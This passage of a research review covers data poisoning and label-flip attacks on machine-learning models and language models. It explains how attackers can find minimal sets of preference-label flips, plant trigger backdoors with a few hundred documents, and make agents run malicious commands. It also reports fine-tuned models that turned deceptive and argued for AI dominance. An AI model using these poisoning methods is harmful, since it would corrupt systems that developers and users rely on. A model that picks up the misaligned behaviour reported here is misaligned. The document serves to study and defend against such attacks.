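The formula gives the minimum number of flips for one exact target. Many different models may be harmful, and an attacker who would accept any of them needs only as many flips as the easiest one requires. In the example, 99 flips can't produce the chosen target, but they might produce a model almost as bad. To use the formula to rule out harm, a developer would have to calculate the minimum for every harmful set of weights, and nobody has a list of those.

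The fixed shift is also a property of the log-linear model. In a real language model, training changes the features as well as the weights. A flip still adds $z$ to the loss, but the gradient of $z$ depends on the model's current parameters, so the shift changes during training and the simple formula no longer applies. However, the paper shows that the shift is also fixed for a linear reward model, so the idea carries over to RLHF when only the reward model's last layer learns from the labels.

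The fixed shift also explains why flipping a label can do more than injecting a new pair. Suppose an honest annotator preferred answer A, but the attacker's target model gives B a 90% probability of being preferred. At the target, the honest label pulls towards A with a strength of 0.9, because A has a probability of only 10%. Flipping the label removes this pull and adds one of 0.1 towards B, a total change of 1. Injecting a copy of the pair with the label reversed adds only the 0.1, so matching one flip would take ten copies. An attacker who writes new pairs can narrow the gap by choosing answers that differ more.

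In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied injected pairs theoretically. Their attacker can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features, which is more power than an annotator has. According to Yang, Xu and Lai's summary of the result, the number of injected pairs grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Nika and colleagues also found that the further the target is from the earlier model, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near that model under attack, compared with RLHF.

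### Why fewer features make redirection cheaper

Kusaka and colleagues start from an attack that already works and look for the fewest label flips that would have the same effect. They assume a reward model with fixed features and trainable weights.

In the simplest case, the reward model's only feature is the length of the answer. An attack that flips the labels of four pairs, where each preferred answer was 50 words shorter than the other, has exactly the same effect as flipping the label of one pair where the preferred answer was 200 words shorter. The labels affect the model's weight on length only through the total difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, and the differences in the flipped pairs add up to 200 words in both cases.

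A reward model with two features registers two such totals, and a cheaper attack has to match both. In general, let $\delta$ list the changes that the original attack makes to the labels, one entry per pair, and let $\zeta$ list the changes in a cheaper attack. Kusaka and colleagues solve

$$\min_{\zeta} \sum_i |\zeta_i| \quad \text{such that} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi\delta$$

The table $\Phi$ records how the two answers in each pair differ, with a column for each pair and a row for each feature. Each label must also stay between "always prefers the first answer" and "always prefers the second". Because the problem allows fractional changes, it is convex, and standard software can find the best solution even for large datasets. Fractional changes are meaningful in practice when several people label each pair, since changing two labels out of five is a change of 0.4.

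With $n$ features and $N$ pairs, the attacker has $n$ totals to match and $N$ labels to adjust. If $N$ is much larger than $n$, many different sets of flips give the same reward model, and some are likely to be much smaller than the original set. In simulations, Kusaka and colleagues began to find smaller sets when there were about five times as many pairs as features. Adding features never reduces the number of flips needed to reach a given reward model, because each one adds a total that the attacker has to match.

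The cost has a lower limit as well. Let $P\delta$ be the part of the planned change that the reward model can register, meaning what remains after removing changes that affect none of the totals. Measured as a total change in the labels, any attack with the same effect costs at least

$$\frac{\sum_i (P\delta)_i^2}{\max_i |(P\delta)_i|}$$

In the simulations, this limit was about a third to a quarter of a simple upper estimate of the cost.

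The analysis assumes that the reward model reaches its ideal weights, that the attacker knows its features, and that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label instead of flipping whole labels. Real labels must be yes or no, so the attacker has to round these probabilities, and the attack that changes fewer labels only approximates the original. If the features change during training, the calculation no longer gives the true minimum number of label changes. In the worst case, the attacker would need to match only one total instead of thousands. Kusaka and colleagues think this is probably too pessimistic, because training is unlikely to settle on the features that suit the attacker best.

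### Experiments with flipped preferences

Research on corrupted preference data began in 2023 and 2024, and many of the early studies combined label flips with other changes. In Rando and Tramèr's *Universal jailbreak backdoors from poisoned human feedback* (2023), the attacker also adds a trigger to the prompts, so the corrupted behaviour is a backdoor. Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) injected new pairs, which taught the reward model to favour text with particular keywords. Neither study measures the effect of relabelling existing pairs alone, and the experiments in which 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor do not measure it either.

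Wu and colleagues (2024) and Wang and colleagues (2024) changed only the labels. According to Kusaka and colleagues, both groups found that RLHF was vulnerable whether or not the attacker could see inside the model, and that existing defences gave limited protection. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) tested DPO with and without triggers. In the tests without triggers, they flipped randomly chosen labels, according to *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025).

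Kusaka and colleagues also repeated the attack by Wang and colleagues, which flips labels so that the model writes longer answers but otherwise changes little. They used two public datasets of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, PKU-SafeRLHF with 73,907 pairs and HH-RLHF with 160,800. They flipped 5% of the labels in each, about 3,700 and 8,000, and trained three models with DPO. They then used their optimisation to find a smaller set of flips and trained the models again.

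| Data | Model | Pairs per feature | Increase in answer length with 5% flipped | Flips saved | Increase in answer length with fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 14 | 25% | 8.2% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 18 | 29% | 10.6% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 44% | 13.4% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 31 | 163% | 20.0% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 39 | 108% | 29.8% | 87% |
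| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 55% | 30.4% | 27% |

The saving rises steadily with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. There was no saving on a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than features. This pattern is good evidence for the theory because it held even though the experiment trained every layer of the models, which broke the assumption of fixed features.

The attacks that flipped fewer labels sometimes had a smaller effect. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the increase in answer length fell by half. Some figures are also imprecise. The 163% increase, for example, has a standard error of 55 percentage points. Even the largest reduction left about 5,600 flipped labels, or 3.5% of the dataset. Longer answers are a nuisance rather than a danger, and the experiment mainly shows that flipping labels can push a model in a chosen direction.

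Entezami and Naseh chose which labels to flip by topic. Their attacker controls the software that a developer uses for RLHF, and a classifier in that software picks out the pairs that contain hate speech. These made up a quarter of the 6,192 pairs sampled from HH-RLHF. Flipping the labels of a quarter of the hate speech pairs, about 390 labels or 6% of the sample, lowered the accuracy of one small reward model from 65.7% to 63.7%. Flipping the labels of all the hate speech pairs lowered it to 59.1%. The accuracy of a reward model based on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

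The researchers then used these reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2 and scored the results with a clean reward model. They report that even the smallest number of flips significantly changed the models' behaviour, though the largest model didn't follow the same pattern as the other two. But the clean reward model was right only about two-thirds of the time, so its scores are a rough measure of the damage. The models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers didn't compare their flips with random ones.

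Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) used much larger shares of wrong labels in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, mainly to test a more robust form of DPO. In an experiment with a log-linear model, they flipped 48,000 of 160,000 SHP labels (30%), which they call a severe stress test rather than an estimate of what happens in practice. In one attack, they flipped the labels of the pairs whose two answers differed most in their features, since these cause the largest shifts.

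They measured the damage by KL divergence, which compares the attacked model's probabilities for 100 candidate answers with those of a model trained on clean labels. It is zero when the probabilities are identical, and it was 0.155 for ordinary DPO. A standard inequality implies that the probability of any group of candidate answers changed by at most 28 percentage points on average. This is a substantial change, though the measure doesn't show whether the new answers were harmful. When the attacker could change fewer labels, the attack sometimes did less damage than the defence against it.

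The evidence on random flips, the natural comparison for chosen ones, is mixed. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), ordinary DPO lost performance quickly as the share of flipped labels rose, though the chance of a flip depended on the pair. With a training method designed for noisy labels, random errors can be almost harmless. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 19,852 comparisons, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. A judge still preferred its answers to those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. These experiments don't settle the question, because none compares the effects of the same small number of chosen and random flips on the same large model.

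### Wrong answers in supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the label is the whole example answer. Whoever writes the answer can put anything in it, so a wrong answer can teach a model far more than a flipped choice between two existing texts. A wrong answer is a label error in a broader sense, since the prompt stays the same.

Wrong data on a few topics can affect the whole model in this way. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave unsafe advice, behaved deceptively and argued for AI dominance in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call broad bad behaviour learned from narrow wrong data *emergent misalignment*. All of the fine-tuning data in the original experiments were bad, so the experiments don't show how many wrong answers it takes to cause this behaviour.

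*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, mixing correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. With subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples, or 1,500, were wrong. With insecure code, it took 75%, or 4,500. The researchers warn that these figures are not a lower limit, because earlier work on data poisoning had changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares. They also didn't search for the most damaging wrong answers, so the worst case for 1,500 examples could be much more serious than mild misalignment.

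The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the model that is strongest in text by morally questionable characters, and called it the "toxic persona" feature. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. If a fine-tuning set contains many wrong answers, the easiest way to fit them may be to act more like a character who gives bad advice, and such a character also behaves badly on other topics.

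When only 5% of the examples (300) were wrong, this feature was already clearly more active, but tests of the model's answers still found no misalignment. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since the change inside the model might have no consequences unless further training strengthens it.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on code, finance, health and law. In each run, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, with between 10% and 90% of the answers correct. In finance, health and law, clear effects on the model's general behaviour appeared only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong. Wrong answers in code had almost no effect at any percentage tested. These results agree fairly well with the study of persona features.

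However, the paper's conclusion claims a dramatic loss of safety with only 10% wrong answers, which contradicts its description of the results. The comparison behind that claim is also unsuitable. The "100% correct" model in the charts is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, not a model fine-tuned on correct answers, so any difference between it and the model trained on 90% correct answers could come from fine-tuning itself.

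The strongest evidence that a small share can be enough comes from *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), which reports that mixing 1% misaligned examples into the data for an ordinary fine-tuning task made a model behave dishonestly. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the thresholds of 25% and 75%, because the studies used different data and looked for different behaviour. A test for dishonesty may detect changes that a handful of general questions would miss.

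Adding good data does not reliably solve the problem. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers mixed unrelated chat data into training sets of bad financial, medical and sports advice, which reduced the misalignment slightly at best. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o was trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, and its bad behaviour could then be limited to certain contexts. On some questions, the misbehaviour was worst at an intermediate share of bad data and declined as the share rose further. A developer therefore can't assume that halving the number of wrong answers will make every kind of misbehaviour less likely.

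The effect also varies widely between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases, stopping training earlier avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. The damage can also be easy to reverse. In the study of persona features, 35 training steps on secure code cut the misalignment from insecure code to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%.

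Some of the variation comes from how researchers measure misalignment. They usually ask another language model to judge the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the results depend on the choice of judge and on the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and the judge may score a confused answer as malicious. A reported threshold such as 25% therefore applies to one model, one kind of wrong answer and one test, so someone who fine-tunes a different model on customer-service replies can't use it as a safe limit.

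## Does the number of wrong examples matter, or their share of the data?

Both can matter, depending on how many correct examples cover the same kind of input. An attacker usually has to corrupt a certain share of the data to lower a model's overall accuracy, so the number of wrong examples needed grows with the dataset. But a fixed number may be enough to change the model's behaviour on a rare kind of input, however large the dataset is.

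The main evidence comes from two studies that seem to contradict each other. In one, researchers calculated that an attacker would need about as many corrupted examples as clean ones. In the other, researchers planted a hidden behaviour in a language model by corrupting 0.00016% of its training text. Both studies involved adding new examples instead of relabelling existing ones, so they are only indirect evidence about label flips.

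### A threshold that grows with the data

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) studies attackers who add corrupted examples to lower a model's overall accuracy. As in Yang, Xu and Lai's analysis of preference labels, the attacker wants training to end at a chosen set of weights, so the gradient at those weights has to be zero. In this case, the chosen weights make the model inaccurate.

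Let $\bar g_c$ be the average gradient over the clean examples and $\bar g_a$ the average over the added ones, both measured at the target weights $w$. Let $\varepsilon_d$ be the number of added examples divided by the number of clean ones. The condition is then

$$\bar g_c + \varepsilon_d\, \bar g_a = 0$$

The added examples have to cancel the push from the clean data. To see how much each one can cancel, Lu and colleagues multiply the equation by $w$. In logistic regression with two classes, an added example then contributes

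$$-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}$$

where $t$ is the target model's score for the example's label, positive if the model agrees with the label. If the target model gets the example wrong, the contribution has the wrong sign and makes the attacker's task harder. If the model gets it right with great confidence, the contribution is close to zero, because training has almost nothing left to correct. The most useful examples have a score of about 1.28 and contribute about −0.28. The attacker therefore needs

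$$\varepsilon_d \ge \tau = \frac{\langle w, \bar g_c\rangle}{0.28}$$

Suppose the numerator is 0.1, so the threshold $\tau$ is about 0.36. The attacker then has to add about 3,600 examples to 10,000 clean ones, or about 36,000 to 100,000. The number grows in proportion to the clean data because $\bar g_c$ is an average, which stays roughly the same when a developer collects more data of the same kind. The minimum number of flipped preference labels for a fixed target grows with the dataset for the same reason.

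Lu and colleagues tested the threshold on image classifiers. They created each target by changing a trained model's weights directly, then searched for added images that would make training produce those weights. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

| Data | Model | Threshold $\tau$ | Loss at the target weights | Loss with 3% added | Loss with 10% added | Loss with a share $\tau$ added |
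|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | logistic regression | 1.15 | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 69.7 |
| MNIST | fully connected network | 2.48 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 19.1 |
| MNIST | convolutional network | 0.98 | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.29 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 20.0 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-34 | 1.08 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 22.8 |

A threshold of 1.15 means 115 added images for every 100 clean ones. When the attacker added that many, the models lost nearly as much accuracy as the target. These thresholds use the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found more informative in practice. The minimum they prove for more than two classes is about a quarter as large for the ten-class datasets and an eleventh as large for TinyImageNet, which puts it between roughly 10% and 62% of the clean data.

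The threshold applies to reaching one exact target, and an attacker can do a lot of harm without reaching that target. Adding 3% was far below every threshold, yet the models still lost between 6 and 23 percentage points.

Changing the target can also let an attacker do the same harm with fewer added examples. Halving all the weights of a logistic regression model makes it less confident but doesn't change its answers. In the MNIST test, this lowered the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54, and the loss with 3% added rose from 23 to 44 points. The threshold shrinks towards zero as the weights do, but the attacker has to add increasingly extreme inputs.

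Without a limit on how extreme an example can be, there may be no threshold. Lu and colleagues show that in least-squares regression, which predicts a number, any nonzero share of added data can produce any target. For example, one house recorded as costing a trillion pounds can ruin a model of house prices. Limits on the inputs help. When the researchers restricted the added images to the normal range of pixel values, the loss for logistic regression with 3% added data fell from 23 points to 11.

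Label flips in classification are limited in this way, since the inputs are genuine and a class label can't be extreme. The number of flips needed for a given fall in overall accuracy therefore probably grows with the size of the dataset. This is an inference from the formula, because Lu and colleagues didn't repeat their experiments with different amounts of the same data.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

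In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of corrupted documents could be enough to poison language models of different sizes. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute jointly ran the study.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents at random through each model's text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

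Each corrupted document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase. To test for it, they gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of its continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

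With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 for all four model sizes. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. With 100 documents, the attack failed on every model.

The number needed differed somewhat between models. In charts from Anthropic's own account of the study, the 7 and 13 billion parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 corrupted documents, and the 600 million parameter model after about 150 to 250. The smallest model also ended up with the weakest backdoor when there were only 250 corrupted documents.

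Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which helps the attacker, but they also train on more clean text, which may dilute the corrupted documents. These two effects could roughly cancel out when models of different sizes are compared. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text are a better test because they keep the model's size fixed. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of corrupted documents in those runs too, but the amount of text varied only fourfold.

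In fine-tuning experiments, which covered a wider range of dataset sizes, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of corrupted examples needed. According to a formula fitted to the results, an 80% success rate takes about 30 corrupted examples in the smaller dataset and 34 in the larger one. They warn that small changes in the data or the fitting method can change the formula.

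The researchers also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. It took 50 to 90 corrupted examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The size of the training steps mattered more than the size of the dataset, and changing it in the smallest dataset moved the required number from 20 to 90. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also describes earlier fine-tuning studies in which tens of corrupted examples were enough to create a backdoor.

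The figure of 250 can't be used as an estimate for label flips. The attacker in this study wrote new documents and put the same invented phrase in all of them. An attacker who only flips labels must use the inputs already in the dataset, most of which resemble other inputs with correct labels.

Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and did not assess whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training afterwards. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that getting a model to write gibberish on cue doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to leak data.

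### More complex behaviour

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and corrupted 0.1% of the text. That is about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

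The researchers compared a rare string of punctuation marks with a more ordinary trigger, a file path containing a company's name. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the malicious command.

| Parameters | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
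| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The same share of corrupted text therefore had very different effects, depending on the model and the trigger. The largest model still produced the command occasionally when 0.0005% of the text was corrupted. That share is about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 250 documents, but producing the command occasionally is a much weaker result than the reliable gibberish in the earlier study.

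All three models read the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of corrupted examples or their share of the data was decisive. It does suggest that larger models learn such backdoors more easily. This fits the idea that faster learning made up for the larger models' extra clean text in the study by Souly and colleagues.

### Do wrong examples have to outvote correct ones?

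One explanation that fits both main studies is that a wrong example competes with correct examples that have similar inputs. Overall accuracy depends on every common kind of input, and a larger dataset contains more correct examples of each, so an attacker has to corrupt more examples to lower it. An invented trigger appears in no correct example, so the attacker needs only enough corrupted examples for the model to learn the behaviour.

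For simple learners, this follows from how they work. The nearest-neighbour rule counts votes, and the 2η bound comes from a similar count of training mistakes. Lu and colleagues' calculation has the same structure but compares gradients instead of votes. For large neural networks, the explanation is an inference, and the evidence is mixed.

The best support comes from another experiment by Souly and colleagues. They took two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned from 90 and 180 corrupted examples to switch to German, and trained them further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these counter-examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and 100 or more reduced its success rate to below 30%. Adding tens of thousands of examples unrelated to the backdoor had made hardly any difference to how easily a model learned it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because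 the counter-examples came after the corrupted ones and the unrelated examples were mixed in with them.

*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), which analyses how the corrupted examples in a backdoor attack move a classifier's boundaries, supports the same conclusion. It argues that an attacker needs more corrupted examples when placing them where there are many clean examples nearby.

The experiment with harmful requests is weaker support than it may seem. For every corrupted example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. With 50 corrupted examples there were 50 refusals, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The larger datasets only added ordinary instructions, which had nothing to do with harmful requests. The experiment shows that unrelated data barely weaken a backdoor, but it doesn't show what would happen if the number of refusals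 grew too.

Some of the results don't fit the explanation, because the order of the training examples can matter, which it wouldn't in a majority vote. When Souly and colleagues put all the corrupted examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 unrelated examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. None of those examples contradicted the backdoor, so a majority vote wouldn't have removed it. The model had apparently forgotten a behaviour that its training no longer reinforced.

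A direct test would keep the number of corrupted examples fixed while adding more documents in which normal text follows the trigger. For label errors, a researcher could flip a fixed number of labels in a rare category, then separately vary the number of correct labels inside and outside that category. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues ran such a test.

### A dataset that grows tenfold

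Suppose a spam filter gives every message the majority label of its category. The training set has 10,000 correctly labelled messages, including 2,000 delivery notices and 30 newsletters from a small charity. The email provider then collects another 90,000 messages, including 18,000 delivery notices but no newsletters from the charity, which has temporarily stopped sending them.

| Category | Messages in the training set | Correct labels in the category | Flips needed to reverse the answer | Flips as a share of all labels |
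|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery notices | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,001 | 10% |
| Delivery notices | 100,000 | 20,000 | 10,001 | 10% |
| Charity newsletters | 10,000 | 30 | 16 | 0.16% |
| Charity newsletters | 100,000 | 30 | 16 | 0.016% |

After the expansion, the number of flips for delivery notices is ten times larger and their share of the data is unchanged, while the number for the charity's newsletters is still 16, so their share falls to a tenth of what it was. A developer who recorded the filter's tolerance for these newsletters as 0.16% would expect it to withstand nearly 160 wrong labels after the expansion, which is ten times too many.

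Even for a rare kind of example, the count is the right measure only if the correct examples of that kind stop increasing as the rest of the data grows. Otherwise, the number of flips needed grows too. If the provider had also collected ten times as many charity newsletters, there would be 300, and reversing the answer would take 151 flips, which is still about 0.15% of the labels.

The conjecture by Wang, Levine and Feizi gives the same result. It divides the size of the training set by the number of clean examples a learner needs. The charity's newsletters now make up a tenth of their former share, so a learner would need about ten times as many random messages to see enough newsletters. The training set has also grown tenfold, so the ratio doesn't change.

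In the extreme case, a trigger appears in no correct example, and a single wrong example would decide a majority vote. The language models needed at least 100 documents, so a majority vote doesn't explain that number, though it may explain why more clean text gave so little protection.

The charity stays as exposed as before only because this filter treats each category separately. A neural network also learns from similar messages, so thousands of correctly labelled newsletters from other charities might protect this one, depending on which features the network used. Growth in the data increases the danger only if the additional errors can be concentrated in one group of messages. If 3% of labels are wrong at random, the total rises from about 300 to 3,000, but the expected number among the charity's 30 newsletters stays at about one.

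### Stating a budget as a share and as a count

A developer should therefore state the budget for overall accuracy as a share of all labels, and the budget for rare inputs and triggers as a count. In the simple filter, reversing the answer for a category with $m$ correct labels out of $n$ takes just over $m/2$ flips, which as a share of the dataset is about

$$\frac{m}{2n}$$

If $m$ grows in proportion to $n$, the share $m/n$ is constant and describes the tolerance well for a dataset of any size. If $m$ is fixed, the share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, so only the count remains meaningful.

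For the spam filter with 100,000 messages, the budget might be 1% of all labels for overall accuracy and 20 labels for any single sender. The charity fails the single-sender test because flipping 16 labels is enough to reverse the filter's answer for it. A sender with 50 correct labels passes because reversing the answer would take 26 flips.

Neither figure can replace the other. One per cent of this dataset is 1,000 labels, and if all of them could fall on one sender, nearly every small sender would fail the test, so the developer would learn little about which ones need attention first. But 20 wrong labels out of 100,000 would hardly affect this filter's overall accuracy, so the developer would learn almost nothing about larger labelling failures from passing a test with 20 flips.

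The developer should also record the size of the dataset and the number of correct examples in each rare group. Without these numbers, nobody can convert a share into a count or tell whether a budget still makes sense after the dataset grows. A trigger usually has no correct examples, so the majority-vote formula gives no useful limit. The experiments with language models don't give one either. The attack worked with 250 documents and failed with 100, but a better-designed attack might succeed with fewer than 100.

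## How is a budget of wrong labels set for a deployed system?

A developer sets a budget by estimating how many labels one person, program or supplier could get wrong, and on which inputs. This estimate should not depend on how many wrong labels the model can withstand, because the model would pass any test based on that number.

The exercise has seven steps:

1. List every source of labels, including paid annotators, users' reports, automated labellers such as language models, and datasets from other organisations.
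2. Record how many labels each source can set, and on which inputs.
3. State which harm matters and how much of it is tolerable.
4. Derive a budget for each source from the mistakes that a single cause could produce.
5. Search for damaging label flips within each budget, and compute certificates if a method exists for the model.
6. Compare the results with the tolerable harm.
7. Repeat the exercise when the data, the sources or the model change.

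### Who and what can set the labels

The list of sources should include people outside the company. Gmail's spam filter uses reports from its users, and *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups tried to mislead it by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Each false report was in effect a label flip. Google, where Bursztein led anti-abuse research, saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. His account is evidence that attackers try this, but it doesn't give the number of reports or say how much they affected the filter.

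An attacker can weaken a limit on reports per account by controlling many accounts. Bursztein notes that limits on what each account can do have encouraged attackers to create fake accounts, which black-market forums sell. If an email provider counts at most five reports from each account and one group controls 300 accounts, the budget is 1,500 labels.

Imported labels can be wrong because somebody misled the organisation that supplied them. VirusTotal is a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products and shares the results. In one case in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, someone made "mutant" variants of a ransomware file and uploaded them to the service. Several antivirus vendors began to classify the variants as ransomware, although most of them wouldn't run. According to AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), a database entry on the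 same case, researchers at the security company McAfee became suspicious because of an unusual rise in reports of that ransomware family. The uploader didn't need access to any labels, because the vendors assigned the wrong ones themselves. Any company that trained a model on the vendors' verdicts would have trained it on those wrong labels.

In *Trust under siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a similar attack on Android malware detectors. They put small malicious patterns into harmless apps so that antivirus products would label the apps as malware, and then poisoned detectors trained on those labels. One uploaded file can mislead several vendors at once, so a developer who imports verdicts from several vendors may have fewer independent sources than vendors.

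MITRE also lists Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users coordinated to fill its training data with racist and offensive language, partly through a command that made it repeat whatever they wrote. Although the definition of poisoning in MITRE's *Poison Training Data* includes changes to labels, the attackers in both cases supplied new data instead of relabelling existing examples. Both cases are good reasons to put outsiders on the list, but they don't help to estimate the number of label flips.

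Paid annotators can all make the same mistake. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers at OpenAI trained models to write summaries, using up to 60,000 labels from people who chose the best of several candidates. The instructions told them to penalise inaccurate and repetitive summaries but not copied ones. The model trained on the most labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers suspected that the labellers had taken a shortcut, because copied text is quick to check, and admitted that they had failed to notice this.

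These labels may have followed the written instructions, but they didn't record the quality the researchers had in mind. Since all the labellers had the same instructions, the problem could affect the whole dataset, not just one person's share.

The researchers also found that by the time they identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from some of that person's labels. The budget of wrong labels for an annotator therefore depends on how quickly someone checks their work. An annotator who labels 100 examples a day and is checked every five days could add 500 wrong labels before anyone notices.

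A software fault can affect more labels than any one person can. In the same project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that people liked least, which the researchers called "maximally bad output". The bug had much the same effect as flipping every preference label.

### Turning the list into budgets

The developer has to describe the harm precisely enough to measure it. Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes useless in general, and they also made it block particular messages to their victims. An email provider might therefore set two limits, such as requiring that wrong labels lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point and that they never change how the filter classifies messages from a hospital or bank.

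The budget for a source is the number of labels that a single cause could make wrong before anyone notices. The table gives an invented example for a spam filter with 100,000 labels.

| Source | Labels | What could go wrong | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 annotators | 40,000 | One annotator mislabels everything | 1,000 |
| Users' reports | 20,000 | One group sends five false reports from each of 300 accounts | 1,500 |
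| A language model | 30,000 | The model mistakes every newsletter for spam | 4,000 |
| An imported dataset | 10,000 | A fault during import reverses every label | 10,000 |

The annotators assign the most labels but have the smallest budget, because the provider assumes that only one of them fails at a time. If all 40 annotators misread the same guideline about receipts, the budget would be the number of receipts they had labelled.

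The imported dataset has the largest budget, but comparing a few dozen labels with the messages would quickly reveal a fault that reverses every label. If the provider always makes this comparison before training, it can leave that fault out of the budget and plan for a less obvious one, such as a supplier's rule that marks all political newsletters as spam.

The provider can test each budget separately if the sources are unlikely to fail at the same time. But if the supplier of the imported dataset used the same language model to label its messages, the two sources could contain the same mistakes, and the provider should treat them as one source.

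A random check of the labels gives a useful budget for overall accuracy. Suppose the provider checks 300 of the 10,000 imported labels and finds no mistakes. The provider can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, so up to about 100 labels may still be wrong.

The check is less useful for small groups. If 16 wrong labels all fall on one charity's newsletters, a random check of 300 labels has about a 61% chance of missing all of them. For targeted harm, a safer budget is the number of labels that the source sets within the group, stated as a count rather than a share of the data.

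The search for damaging flips should cover only the labels that the source can set. Let $S$ be the set of examples that a source labels and $r_S$ its budget. The worst-case damage from that source is

$$D_S = \max_{\substack{\tilde{y} \in B_{r_S}(y) \\ \tilde{y}_i = y_i \text{ for } i \notin S}} H\big(A(X, \tilde{y})\big)$$

This damage may be much less than the damage from the same number of flips anywhere in the dataset. An annotator who labels 1,000 messages, none of them from hospitals or anything similar, may be unable to change the filter's answers for hospitals.

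If the search finds more harm than the developer can tolerate, they have to reduce the source's budget, change the model or knowingly accept the risk. A prediction passes if its certificate covers the budget. If the search finds nothing and no useful certificate exists, as with large language models, the developer should record the result as unknown, not as safe.

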